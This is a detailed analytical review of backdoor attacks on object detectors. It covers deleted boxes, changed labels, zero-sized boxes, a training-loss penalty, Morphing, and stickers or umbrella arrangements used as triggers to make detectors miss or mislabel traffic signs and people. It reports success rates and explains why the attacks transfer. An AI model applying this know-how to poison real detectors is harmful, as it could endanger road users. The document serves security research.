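Most experiments so far covered one or two detectors each and used different triggers, datasets and definitions of success, so their success rates are hard to compare across families. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues ran the same attacks on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO using COCO. They repeated the attacks on these three detectors and YOLOv5 using the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of street photographs with annotated signs.

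The trigger was a blue square digitally pasted onto an object. Its sides were a tenth as long as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. Objects with a shorter side under 40 pixels got no trigger, because the square would have been smaller than 4 pixels. On COCO, the square sat in the middle of the object. On MTSD, Dunnett and colleagues trained separate detectors with the square high on the sign, low on it, and in both places. The MTSD figures below are averages over the three unless stated otherwise.

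### Deleted boxes and changed labels

The simplest disappearance attack in the study deletes the boxes of triggered objects of any class and leaves the training procedure alone. It gave these results:

| Detector | COCO: ASR (%) | COCO: clean mAP, before and after | MTSD: ASR (%) | MTSD: clean mAP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35.1 | 39.2, 37.3 | 59.0 | 58.5, 55.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.7 | 37.0, 36.6 | 4.2 | 55.3, 50.4 |
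| DINO | 97.4 | 50.4, 38.0 | 94.4 | 59.3, 56.3 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 65.1 | 60.9, 54.9 |

DINO was by far the most susceptible on both datasets. On COCO, its ASR was 97%, and it also lost a quarter of its clean mAP. This loss of accuracy can't explain the ASR, because DINO was still about as accurate on clean images as FCOS, which missed only about a third of the triggered objects. On MTSD, DINO lost only three points of mAP, so a buyer would have had less reason to notice a problem.

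The order of the other detectors varies more between datasets. Faster R-CNN was slightly more susceptible than FCOS on COCO but far less susceptible on MTSD, where it still found about 96% of the triggered signs. Dunnett and colleagues don't report how many triggered objects clean detectors miss. The MTSD result implies that this number is at most a few percent for Faster R-CNN on that dataset. On COCO, ordinary misses could account for part of the 35% and 40%.

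For misclassification, they used the changed labels of Chan and colleagues:

| Detector | COCO: ASR (%) | COCO: TDR (%) | MTSD: ASR (%) | MTSD: TDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 34.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5 | 44.7 | 95.7 | 85.7 |
| DINO | 99.3 | 58.3 | 94.1 | 5.8 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 96.6 | 3.1 |

The detectors differ in whether the attacker's label replaces the correct one or appears alongside it, although they all look equally vulnerable when judged by ASR alone. On MTSD, Faster R-CNN must have assigned both labels to at least 81% of the triggered signs, whereas DINO and YOLOv5 almost never assigned the correct label.

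DINO is not the easiest target for every attack, though. Dunnett and colleagues also tested Morph, which adds objects with triggers to empty parts of the training images. On MTSD, its misclassification ASR was 22% against DINO and between 60% and 71% against the other three detectors. DINO's TDR was 42%, so more than a third of the triggered signs received neither the attacker's label nor the correct one.

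### How many predictions answer for one object

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences partly to label assignment. In their account, DINO and YOLOv5 match each annotated object to a single prediction during training. If the attacker changes the object's label, the whole classification loss for that object applies to that one prediction and pushes it away from the correct class. FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread the loss over several predictions, some of which can keep the correct class.

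This fits the MTSD figures, where the TDR is 6% or less in DINO and YOLOv5 and at least 34% in FCOS and Faster R-CNN. Poisoning more images also helped the attacker as the account predicts. It could suppress the duplicate detections in DINO and YOLOv5, but some remained in FCOS and Faster R-CNN even at a nominal poisoning rate of 100%.

However, YOLOv5 can match several predictions to one object, because training can assign the object to more than one anchor, according to *YOLOv5 Architecture*, a description by the detector's makers, Ultralytics. According to MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv5*, the guide to another implementation, YOLOv5 accepts an anchor if its width and height are each within a set factor of the object's, which is four in the standard settings. Each accepted anchor then counts as positive in the cell that contains the object's centre and in up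 to two neighbouring cells. *High-Performance Fine Defect Detection in Artificial Leather* (2023), which proposes a modified version of this rule, also puts the number of cells at two or three.

The person in the street photograph has a box 80 pixels wide and 200 high. Four of YOLOv5's nine standard anchors are within a factor of four of the box in both width and height: those measuring 30 by 61, 59 by 119, 116 by 90 and 156 by 198 pixels. With up to three cells for each anchor, YOLOv5 assigns up to 12 predictions to the person, compared with one in YOLOv3 and about nine in FCOS. Dunnett and colleagues used a larger version of YOLOv5 with different anchors, so the number would differ, but it would still usually be more than one. YOLOv5 is therefore like FCOS and Faster R-CNN in usually assigning several predictions to each object, so its TDR of 3% contradicts the explanation.

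DINO matches its ordinary queries to objects one to one. During training it also receives noisy copies of the annotated boxes and learns to correct them, so one object can still supervise several predictions.

The COCO results also conflict with the account, which predicts that DINO would keep the correct label less often than Faster R-CNN. DINO kept it on 58% of triggered objects and Faster R-CNN on 45%. One-to-one matching may help an attack replace a label under some conditions, but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

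The account fits disappearance attacks better. If DINO's high ASR comes from how it matches queries to boxes, its lead should shrink in an attack that leaves the boxes alone. The background patches of Cheng and colleagues test this because they change no annotations. When Dunnett and colleagues trained and tested with fixed-size patches on COCO, the ASR was 56% on FCOS, 62% on Faster R-CNN and 51% on DINO, so DINO lost the large lead it had when boxes were deleted. The lead partly returned when the training patches varied in size and the test patches scaled with the object, with an ASR of 80% on DINO, 55% on FCOS and 62% on Faster R-CNN. DINO's clean mAP was only 38.5 in that version, so the patches had also considerably reduced its general accuracy.

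A more controlled test would change the assignment rule within one detector. Zhang, Chi and colleagues did this with clean images when they swapped the rules between FCOS and RetinaNet. Repeating the swap with poisoned images would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

### Three losses on one confident prediction

The second part of the explanation is the classification loss. Faster R-CNN uses softmax cross-entropy, which makes the class probabilities sum to 1. YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately as present or absent. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, a weighted version of binary cross-entropy.

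Suppose the attacker has changed the label of the person in the blue T-shirt from "person" to "bicycle", and a prediction on that person gives "person" a score of 0.9 and "bicycle" a score of 0.05. Softmax cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the new label, so the loss is

$$-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$$

Binary cross-entropy adds a term for wrongly reporting a person to one for missing the bicycle:

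$$-\ln(1-0.9) - \ln 0.05 = 2.30 + 3.00 = 5.30$$

Focal loss multiplies each of these terms by a weight. The copy of an FCOS implementation on Hugging Face uses the common settings $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 2$, which give

$$0.75 \times 0.9^2 \times 2.30 + 0.25 \times 0.95^2 \times 3.00 = 1.40 + 0.68 = 2.08$$

The size of the loss matters less than how strongly it pushes the "person" score down. One can measure that push as the slope of the loss with respect to the raw "person" score, the number that the network computes before converting it to a value between 0 and 1. The table follows the push as training lowers the score:

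| "Person" score | Softmax cross-entropy (Faster R-CNN) | Binary cross-entropy (YOLOv5) | Focal loss (FCOS, DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

When the score for the original class is 0.9, the three losses push it down almost equally hard. At 0.2, binary cross-entropy pushes about 12 times as hard as focal loss. Dunnett and colleagues note that YOLOv5 penalises even a modest probability for the original class, while focal loss barely penalises it. A detector trained with focal loss can therefore learn the attacker's label and still give "person" a low score.

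This explanation fits the table's COCO results but not its MTSD results. Softmax cross-entropy pushes the correct class down as hard as binary cross-entropy does, yet on MTSD the correct label survived on 86% of signs in Faster R-CNN and 3% in YOLOv5. DINO, which uses focal loss, kept only 6%. On COCO, the two detectors with focal loss kept more correct labels than Faster R-CNN, as the explanation predicts. Label assignment would explain the MTSD results only if YOLOv5 were a one-to-one detector, which it isn't.

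A weak leftover score matters only if it exceeds the lowest score that counts as a detection. Dunnett and colleagues don't state their cut-off, but the software library they used for this detector has a default of 0.05 (PyTorch, *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*). The library's default for FCOS is 0.2, but it applies to the square root of the product of the class score and a score for how central the position is (PyTorch, *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.fcos*). With a centrality score of 0.8, a "person" score just over 0.05 is enough, so the two defaults are closer than they look.

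If the study kept these defaults, some of the "surviving" labels may have confidence scores so low that a driver-assistance system would discard them. In Faster R-CNN, a single region could produce both labels, because the classification head code, in the copy that Debian distributes, turns each of a region's class scores into a separate detection and runs NMS separately for each class. A region with 0.93 for "bicycle" and 0.06 for "person" would count towards both ASR and TDR.

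A correct detection is more likely to remain when the detector classifies many regions. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN passes up to 1,000 proposals to the head at test time, and one of them is enough to preserve the correct label. As a rough illustration, if 20 proposals covered a sign well and each had an independent 10% chance of keeping the correct class above the cut-off, at least one would do so 88% of the time. Proposals on the same sign are far from independent, but the calculation suggests that the number of predictions at test time could matter as much as the number matched to each object during training.

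The same score cut-off also affects measured disappearance, because an object is less likely to count as missing when the cut-off is low. Chan and colleagues used 0.5 and found a much higher ASR on Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues varied the IoU threshold for their own attack and found little change up to 0.8, but they don't report varying the score cut-off. Recounting the existing detections at score cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.5 would need no new training and could change the comparison considerably.

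### Dilution among background predictions

Dunnett and colleagues also argue that data poisoning is less effective at making objects disappear than at changing their class, because deleting a box affects only a few predictions, and the thousands that were already background dilute their effect.

The two attacks share a quantity that makes this testable. In both, one can ask how many triggered objects the detector still finds under their correct class. For changed labels this is the TDR, and for deleted boxes it is 100% minus the ASR. If dilution were equally important everywhere, the last column of this table would be clearly higher in every row:

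| Dataset | Detector | Correct class still found, label changed (%) | Correct class still found, box deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 75.9 | 64.9 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 44.7 | 60.4 |
| COCO | DINO | 58.3 | 2.6 |
| MTSD | FCOS | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| MTSD | Faster R-CNN | 85.7 | 95.8 |
| MTSD | DINO | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| MTSD | YOLOv5 | 3.1 | 35.0 |

Deleting the box was clearly less effective than changing the label in YOLOv5 and somewhat less effective in Faster R-CNN. In FCOS, one attack worked better on COCO and the other on MTSD. In DINO, the two attacks worked equally well on MTSD, but deleting the box worked far better on COCO. The comparison is imperfect because the poisoning rates, which Dunnett and colleagues took from the original studies, differ between attacks. Even so, dilution seems to depend on how each detector averages its loss.

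The clearest case is YOLOv5, which averages the objectness error over all the predictions on a feature map, but the class error only over predictions assigned to an object. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the coarsest map has 1,200 predictions, and up to six of them are assigned to the person in the T-shirt. An attacker who deletes the person's box therefore affects at most 0.5% of the terms in the objectness average. An attacker who changes the person's label affects a third of the terms in the class average, if the person, the car and the bicycle have six predictions each.

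FCOS should be affected much less. Its focal loss sets the target for "person" to 0 in both attacks, so the gradient on that score is the same. Ordinary background adds little, since 17,000 background points with a "person" score of 0.01 contribute a total gradient of about 0.04, compared with 7.4 from nine points on the person with a score of 0.9. PyTorch's code then divides the loss by the number of positive points, so a large background doesn't shrink the result. This fits the similar figures for the two attacks on FCOS.

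DINO also uses focal loss, and its equal figures on MTSD fit the same reasoning, but the large difference on COCO does not. Deleting boxes also left DINO with a lower clean mAP on COCO than changing labels did (38.0 compared with 46.1), which suggests that the two attacks differed in overall strength as well as in kind.

The T-shirt study left open whether its attack failed on Faster R-CNN because the classification head ignored background regions far from any annotated box during training. The new results help answer this. PyTorch's version of Faster R-CNN has no such rule and labels every region with an IoU below 0.5 as background, including regions on an object without a box. Unless Dunnett and colleagues changed this default, their detector trained on the signs whose boxes had been deleted as background, and the ASR was still only 4%. The rule may have contributed to the T-shirt attack's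 failure, but Faster R-CNN can resist without it.

### Boxes of zero size

Dunnett and colleagues also compared deleted boxes with the zero-sized boxes of *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*. On MTSD, zero-sized and deleted boxes had nearly the same ASR on FCOS (62% and 59%), Faster R-CNN (4% for both) and YOLOv5 (65% for both). On DINO, the ASR was 28% with zero-sized boxes and 94% with deleted ones.

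The assignment rules may explain this. In FCOS, a positive point has to lie inside the box, and a box with no area contains no points. In YOLOv5, the ratio of an anchor's width to a box width of zero is infinite, so no anchor matches. Both detectors therefore treat the object as if its box were missing.

DINO, in contrast, has to match every annotated box to a query, even if the box has no area. When the attacker supplies such a box, the loss trains the matched query to predict the sign's class correctly but shrink its box to a point.

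If DINO learned to predict zero-sized boxes perfectly, the ASR would still be high, because a point has an IoU of 0 with the real sign. This may have happened on COCO, where the attack with zero-sized boxes reached an ASR of 98%. On MTSD, the small size of the signs may have weakened the training signal. DETR and its descendants measure coordinate error as a share of the image, so in an image 1,000 pixels wide, shrinking the box of a 30-pixel sign to nothing corrects a width error of 3%, compared with 30% for an object 300 pixels wide. Counting detections of the correct class near each object, of any box size, would show whether the objects on COCO disappeared or only received tiny boxes.

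A comparison of families can depend heavily on a detail of the attack, as the 66-point difference on a single detector shows. On MTSD, DINO appears much more susceptible than FCOS with deleted boxes, but would appear less susceptible with zero-sized boxes.

### A penalty that works on every family

Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, which requires control of training, adds a penalty on the correct class of triggered objects. For one such object with box $b$, the penalty is

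$$P = \sum_{j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}_j,\, b) > \rho} -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z_j - \tau)\right]$$

Here $\hat{b}_j$ is the box of prediction $j$, $z_j$ is its raw score for the object's correct class, and $\sigma$ converts a raw score to a value between 0 and 1. The thresholds $\rho$ and $\tau$ set how much overlap and confidence the attacker tolerates. The full training loss is the ordinary detection loss plus $\lambda P$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. For Faster R-CNN, $z_j$ becomes the log-odds of the correct class against all other classes combined, because softmax scores depend on one another.

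The slope of this penalty never exceeds 1, although they call it a log-barrier penalty, which suggests a slope that grows without limit. If $\tau$ is 0, a prediction with a score of 0.9 has a penalty of 2.30 and a slope of 0.90, the same values as the "person" term of binary cross-entropy. The penalty differs from an ordinary loss mainly in which predictions it covers and how much it weighs them.

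In Faster R-CNN, for example, the head averages its classification loss over 512 sampled regions, so one region with a "person" score of 0.9 contributes a push of 0.9/512, or about 0.002. The formula defines the penalty as a sum, so with $\lambda = 1$ the same region contributes 0.9. This push does not compete with the background or with people who still have boxes.

The penalty raised the disappearance ASR above 90% on every detector:

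| Detector | COCO: ASR (%) | COCO: change in clean mAP | MTSD: ASR (%) | MTSD: change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 97.0 | −1.2 | 93.8 | −2.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5 | −0.9 | 94.9 | −1.3 |
| DINO | 97.6 | −6.0 | 97.8 | −6.1 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 93.0 | −3.7 |

Faster R-CNN went from the lowest ASR on MTSD, 4%, to the second highest, and it lost the least clean accuracy. A two-stage detector can therefore hold this backdoor, and Faster R-CNN resisted it earlier because ordinary training on poisoned data didn't implant it. That resistance may give some protection to a company that trains Faster R-CNN itself on photographs from strangers, but it doesn't protect one that downloads a trained model, because whoever trained it could have used a different loss.

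For misclassification, the penalty removed most of the surviving correct labels. TDR fell to between 1.5% and 3.2% on COCO, and from 86% to 4% in Faster R-CNN on MTSD. The exception was YOLOv5, where ASR fell from 96.6% to 92.0% and TDR rose from 3.1% to 7.5%, so the attacker would have done better without the penalty. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the penalty duplicates what binary cross-entropy already does, and the formula supports this. They also had to set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for YOLOv5, compared with 1 for the others, to avoid damaging its clean accuracy.

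The higher poisoning rate, 50% of the images, could explain some of the improvement, so Dunnett and colleagues varied the rate for each attack on MTSD, with the trigger at random positions. Poisoning more objects raised the ASR of the deleted boxes but also lowered clean mAP, and no rate brought FCOS close to what the penalty achieved. They conclude that disappearance attacks need control of training and that data poisoning alone is consistently unreliable. This is too strong, because in their own results deleted boxes alone gave an ASR of 94% on DINO and lowered clean mAP by three points, half as much as the penalty did. Ma and colleagues' T-shirt attack had also succeeded on three one-stage detectors through poisoned data alone.

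Dunnett and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why the penalty should work so widely. They consider a final layer that computes the correct-class score $z$ as a weighted sum of features $h$. If the features stay fixed, the penalty by itself changes the score during training at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\lambda\,\sigma(z-\tau)\,\lVert h \rVert^2$$

This is always negative and doesn't involve anchors, proposals or queries, which fits the similar success rates across families. But it covers only the penalty's effect on training. The ordinary loss raises the same class score on objects without a trigger, and it may sometimes outweigh the penalty. The claim that clean accuracy stays intact also assumes that the trigger's features are uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. DINO's six-point drop suggests that this is only roughly true.

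Part of that loss may come from extra training rather than from the backdoor itself. Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on COCO is 37.0, the same figure that PyTorch publishes for its pretrained weights. Dunnett and colleagues probably used such weights as their baseline, so the drop would include the effect of any further training. On MTSD they trained the clean detector themselves, but they then trained it further to add the backdoor. Comparing the backdoored detector with one given the same extra training on clean images only would separate the two effects.

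### Other differences between the detectors

FCOS and Faster R-CNN are the best-matched pair in the study. PyTorch's standard versions of both use a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid, and both scale the shorter side of an image to 800 pixels as long as the longer side stays within 1,333. They still differ in label assignment, loss, sampling and score computation. Deleted boxes gave them almost the same ASR on COCO, but on MTSD the rate was 59% for FCOS and 4% for Faster R-CNN. Since the backbone and image size are the same, something about the traffic signs or the training on them must interact with the detectors' design, but the study doesn't identify it.

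YOLOv5 differs from the other detectors in almost every way. It has a different backbone, CSPDarknet, and the large version in the study normally takes images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. According to MMYOLO, its training always combines four photographs into one, then rescales the result at random. Each trigger therefore appears in several sizes and surroundings, which could make a backdoor more robust. The rescaling could equally hide a 4-pixel trigger by shrinking it to two pixels. Training YOLOv5 without this augmentation would reveal more about the model than another comparison with DINO.

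The starting weights and the length of training varied too. On MTSD, Dunnett and colleagues started from COCO-trained weights where these were available, lowered the learning rate by a factor of ten and trained for 50 epochs. For the attack with the penalty, they started from a detector already trained on the signs. Each family also kept its own standard training programme, which is realistic but means the detectors differed in more than their architecture.

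Dunnett and colleagues repeated the penalty attack on MTSD with squares of other colours, again at random positions. For FCOS, the disappearance ASR was 84% with the blue square and 93% to 96% with green, red, yellow and multicoloured ones. For DINO, it was 92% with blue and 95% to 99% with the others. The trigger's colour alone can thus shift the ASR by about 12 points. That is more than the whole spread between the four families' rates under the penalty, so that spread is weak evidence that the families differ. The effect of colour is far too small to explain the 90-point gap between DINO and Faster R-CNN when the attacker could only delete boxes.

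## From pasted triggers to real objects in front of a camera

The three-family comparison measured success rates using a blue square pasted onto images by software. Every copy had the same colour and sharp edges and faced the camera directly. A real sticker on a road sign looks different in almost every frame and is barely visible from far away.

Suppose someone puts a sticky note 7.6 cm wide on a sign 75 cm wide, and a phone on a car's dashboard films it in 4K, with 3,840 pixels across and a horizontal field of view of about 65 degrees. The width of the note in pixels is

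$$w = \frac{fW}{Z} \approx \frac{3{,}000 \times 0.076}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the width of the note and $Z$ its distance, both in metres. The note is 23 pixels wide at 10 metres and 4 pixels at 60 metres. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN then shrinks the frame to 1,333 pixels across, which leaves 8 pixels and just over 1. Dunnett and colleagues left out pasted triggers smaller than 4 pixels, so their detectors had few examples of what a distant sticker looks like.

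The square also looks like a narrow trapezoid when the sign is seen from the side, the car's movement blurs it, and the printer and sunlight change its shade of blue. The person who attaches it may put it somewhere other than where it appeared in the training images.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* reports how much several of these disturbances affect a backdoor attack on YOLOv5. The trigger was a picture of a face, pasted onto people in COCO photographs to make the detector miss them. The disturbances were also added with software, so these figures don't come from tests of a real trigger in front of a camera. The last column is for a detector that the attackers also trained on noise optimised to hide the trigger.

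| Disturbance | ASR, ordinary backdoor (%) | ASR, backdoor trained with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.7 | 82.1 |
| Heaviest rain tested | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Motion blur, degree 20 | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| Motion blur, degree 50 | 21.2 | 34.1 |
| Colour saturation cut to 40% | 35.7 | 59.0 |

Rain weakened the trigger only slightly because the drops seldom cover all of it. Strong blur stopped both versions from working. The saturation test, which is meant to represent changes in light, is weak evidence about sunny and cloudy days because real light also changes brightness and casts shadows.

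The size of the training triggers mattered at least as much. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR was 86% when the pasted trigger scaled with the person's size, but only 20% with Chan and colleagues' earlier method, which the paper describes as using triggers of constant size.

The gap between software and reality also affects adversarial patches, which need no backdoor. *REAP* (2023) is a benchmark that digitally renders these patches onto more than 14,000 traffic signs with realistic perspective and lighting. Its experiments suggest that a patch's success in simpler simulations does not predict how well it works in practice.

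### How each design handles a change of size

When a sign doubles in size, a detector with a feature pyramid, such as FCOS, detects it on a feature map with twice the stride, where the sign covers about as many positions as before. A sticker that grows with the sign should therefore give the prediction layers similar input at both sizes.

Faster R-CNN's classification head also resamples every proposal to a fixed-size grid, which is seven by seven cells in PyTorch's version. A note a tenth as wide as the sign therefore spans 0.7 of a cell, regardless of how far the car is from the sign.

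DINO uses several feature maps, and its queries learn where to sample each of them. The original DETR has only one coarse map, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found its backdoor so sensitive to patch size.

These are expectations based on the designs, and none of the three mechanisms can recover detail that the camera never recorded. Dunnett and colleagues make the argument more formally. If the backbone's features move and scale with the image, and the training triggers vary in position and size, the network should learn to recognise the trigger at any position and size. But in real backbones, the features scale with the image only approximately.

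Cheng and colleagues trained detectors on COCO with background patches of one size, then scaled the test patches to each object. The disappearance ASR fell to 38% on Faster R-CNN, 33% on FCOS and 32% on DINO, a relative drop of 37% to 40% from the rates with test patches of the training size. When the training patches varied in size, none of the detectors lost any ASR.

In this test, all three designs handled an unfamiliar patch size about equally badly, and varied training data fixed the problem in each. The patches were still digital, so the test isolates the effect of size from the other changes a camera introduces.

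### Stickers on moving cars and roadside signs

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested real triggers on several detector architectures. It found that the usual method of pasting triggers into the training images works on classifiers but does not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors.

Doan and colleagues' test set has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. They filmed traffic signs with a phone mounted on a dashboard, driving past at 30 to 80 km/h and recording from 10 to 60 metres away. They put sticky notes at the top or bottom of the signs, or just outside them, and used a flower sticker as a second trigger. They filmed vehicles from a drone flying 20 metres above moving cars that had one of two other stickers on top. The videos include direct sunlight and shade, and some have no trigger, as a control.

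To overcome the poor transfer, Dunnett and colleagues developed the Morphing attack, called Morph in the three-family comparison. Morphing divides a training image into a grid and adds objects with triggers to some of the empty cells. The added pictures include photographs of physical triggers from a separate collection, so the detector can learn what a real sticker looks like. The method needs that collection and scenes with enough empty space.

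Doan and colleagues describe Morphing as remarkably successful with physical triggers, even when the poisoned annotations are correct. In their demonstration videos, stickers make detectors classify stop, give way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, so a car that relied on such a detector might speed up at a stop sign. Stickers also make detectors classify cars as motorcycles, and further videos show signs that the detector misses altogether.

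### Deleted boxes on photographed signs

Dunnett and colleagues compared detectors that they had trained on MTSD with only pasted squares as triggers. They tested them on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which comes from Doan and colleagues and contains photographs of real signs with real triggers.

For the fixed positions, they tested each detector on real signs with stickers in the same place as its training squares. For random positions, they trained one detector with the square anywhere on the sign. They tested it with pasted squares at random positions and with real stickers at all of the fixed ones. These are the disappearance rates:

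| Detector | Attack | Fixed: pasted, ASR (%) | Fixed: real, ASR (%) | Random: pasted, ASR (%) | Random: real, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Deleted boxes | 59.0 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| FCOS | Penalty | 93.8 | 59.6 | 83.7 | 62.3 |
| YOLOv5 | Deleted boxes | 65.1 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| YOLOv5 | Penalty | 93.0 | 65.6 | 87.1 | 68.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Deleted boxes | 4.2 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
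| Faster R-CNN | Penalty | 94.9 | 62.0 | 89.4 | 63.2 |
| DINO | Deleted boxes | 94.4 | 70.3 | 87.2 | 71.7 |
| DINO | Penalty | 97.8 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 76.8 |

In the box-deletion attack, DINO kept about three quarters of its attack success rate (ASR) when real stickers replaced the pasted ones, YOLOv5 kept about half, and FCOS kept a quarter. Faster R-CNN's ASR was already close to zero with pasted stickers.

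Some of the remaining misses may be unrelated to the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues don't report how many of these signs a clean detector misses, but their other attacks give a rough idea. On FCOS, deleted boxes, zero-sized boxes and Morphing all had an ASR between 12% and 15% on real signs, for both fixed and random positions, although their rates with pasted triggers ranged from 7% to 62%. Most likely, FCOS misses about one in seven of these signs anyway, and the backdoor from deleted boxes hardly transferred.

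The same check supports the result for DINO. After training with zero-sized boxes at random positions, DINO missed only 5% of the real signs with stickers, so most of its 70% disappearance rate must come from the backdoor rather than from general difficulty with these photographs. YOLOv5 lies in between. Its lowest disappearance rate on real signs across all the attacks was 20%, so ordinary misses could account for up to 20 points of its 36%.

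The penalty, which requires control of training, made the attack much more effective on real signs, raising the ASR to about 60% or more on every detector, including Faster R-CNN. With pasted triggers, which closely matched the training images, the penalty had given all four detectors similar ASRs, between 93% and 98%, but on real signs DINO's ASR was about 20 points higher than the others'.

Placing pasted triggers at random positions makes the test harder, and this affected the one-stage detectors most. With deleted boxes, the ASR fell by 48 points on YOLOv5 and 32 on FCOS, but only 7 on DINO. DINO's queries may gather evidence from the whole sign, which would make the sticker's position matter less. Or DINO may have learned the trigger well enough that it could handle a harder task.

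On real signs, training with the square at random positions instead of a fixed one did little to weaken the attack. With the penalty, random positions worked slightly better on three detectors and eight points worse on DINO. An attacker would therefore not need to decide in advance exactly where the sticker will go. The study tests each detector only with the placement used in its training, so it doesn't show how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack. Training with the square high on the sign and testing with a sticker low on it would measure this.

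### Why false labels transfer better than disappearance

In the misclassification attack, the same detectors usually still reported the attacker's class on real signs. The correct class, however, came back. These are the results for fixed positions:

| Detector | Attack | ASR, pasted (%) | ASR, real (%) | TDR, pasted (%) | TDR, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Changed labels | 93.3 | 79.8 | 34.5 | 81.2 |
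| FCOS | Penalty | 96.4 | 85.2 | 6.8 | 44.4 |
| YOLOv5 | Changed labels | 96.6 | 82.1 | 3.1 | 21.8 |
| YOLOv5 | Penalty | 92.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 30.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Changed labels | 95.7 | 94.1 | 85.7 | 99.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Penalty | 97.8 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 26.8 |
| DINO | Changed labels | 94.1 | 79.8 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| DINO | Penalty | 95.7 | 81.5 | 2.0 | 18.5 |

On Faster R-CNN, the label-changing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% on real signs, the highest in the table. The detector also reported the correct class on 99% of those signs, so at least 93% must have received both labels. DINO and YOLOv5 still reported the correct class on only 22%.

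A weakly recognised trigger would produce this pattern if the detection cut-off is low. Suppose a detector scores each class separately and normally gives a stop sign a raw "stop" score of 3, which converts to 0.95, and a raw "110 km/h" score of −6, which converts to 0.002. A pasted trigger changes the raw scores to −5 and 3, so only the false label remains. If a faded, tilted sticker has half the effect, the raw scores are −1 and −1.5, which convert to 0.27 and 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.05, the detector reports both labels. The misclassification attack counts as a success, but a disappearance attack that lowered the "stop" score by the same amount would count as a failure because the detector would still report the stop sign.

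With a score cut-off of 0.5, the detector in this example would output neither label, so the comparison between the two attacks also depends on the cut-off.

Correct labels that survived the attack may also explain part of the disagreement with Doan and colleagues, who found that pasted triggers don't work in the real world. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, most signs kept their correct label, so one could reasonably call the attack a failure. That conclusion is hard to defend for DINO and YOLOv5, where pasted squares that scaled with the sign were enough to replace the label on most real signs.

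### Morphing on four detectors

Dunnett and colleagues also ran Morphing themselves, with these results for fixed positions:

| Detector | Misclassification ASR, pasted (%) | Misclassification ASR, real (%) | Disappearance ASR, pasted (%) | Disappearance ASR, real (%) | Clean mAP before and after disappearance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 60.0 | 76.7 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 58.5, 56.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 54.4 | 50.7 | 60.9, 45.6 |
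| Faster R-CNN | 70.6 | 75.7 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 55.3, 54.2 |
| DINO | 22.3 | 42.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 59.3, 41.4 |

Misclassification, which uses a method built around physical triggers, was the only attack in the study that worked better with real stickers than with pasted squares on all four detectors. Even so, changing only the labels gave a higher ASR on real signs in every case.

The disappearance version had a high ASR only on DINO and YOLOv5, the two detectors that also lost 18 and 15 points of clean mAP. They may have missed some signs because they had become worse at detecting signs of any kind. Dunnett and colleagues also had to adapt this version to apply to every class, and its inventors might have tuned it better. The results suggest that Morphing doesn't work equally well on every design, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the designs.

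### Triggers that are real from the start

An attacker can avoid the shift from pasted to real triggers by training on photographs of the real trigger, as Ma and colleagues did with their T-shirt. *CIS-BA* describes an attack that needs no new photographs because the trigger is an arrangement of two ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead.

The attacker finds this arrangement by comparing annotated boxes. The top edge of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and its left and right edges must lie between those of the umbrella's box. Of the 118,287 training photographs in COCO, 1,779 contained at least one such pair. The attacker deletes the person's box in these photographs or changes its class to "stop sign". A dishonest annotator could do this because it doesn't require changing the pixels or the training procedure.

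The test ran YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine iPhone videos. In the six videos where the umbrella stayed overhead, the disappearance ASR averaged 99.7% for YOLOv3 and 98.8% for YOLOv8. It stayed above 96% in a video where the distance reached 17 metres, about where a small printed trigger would start to fade.

The other three videos include control frames, in which the same people held the same umbrellas in positions that broke the rule. The detectors with the disappearance backdoor missed the person in only 0.5% and 1.6% of these frames, so the umbrella's presence alone doesn't explain the attack. But in one video, the misclassification backdoor in YOLOv8 fired in 11% of the frames where it should not have. Such errors tended to occur when the umbrella was very close to the required position.

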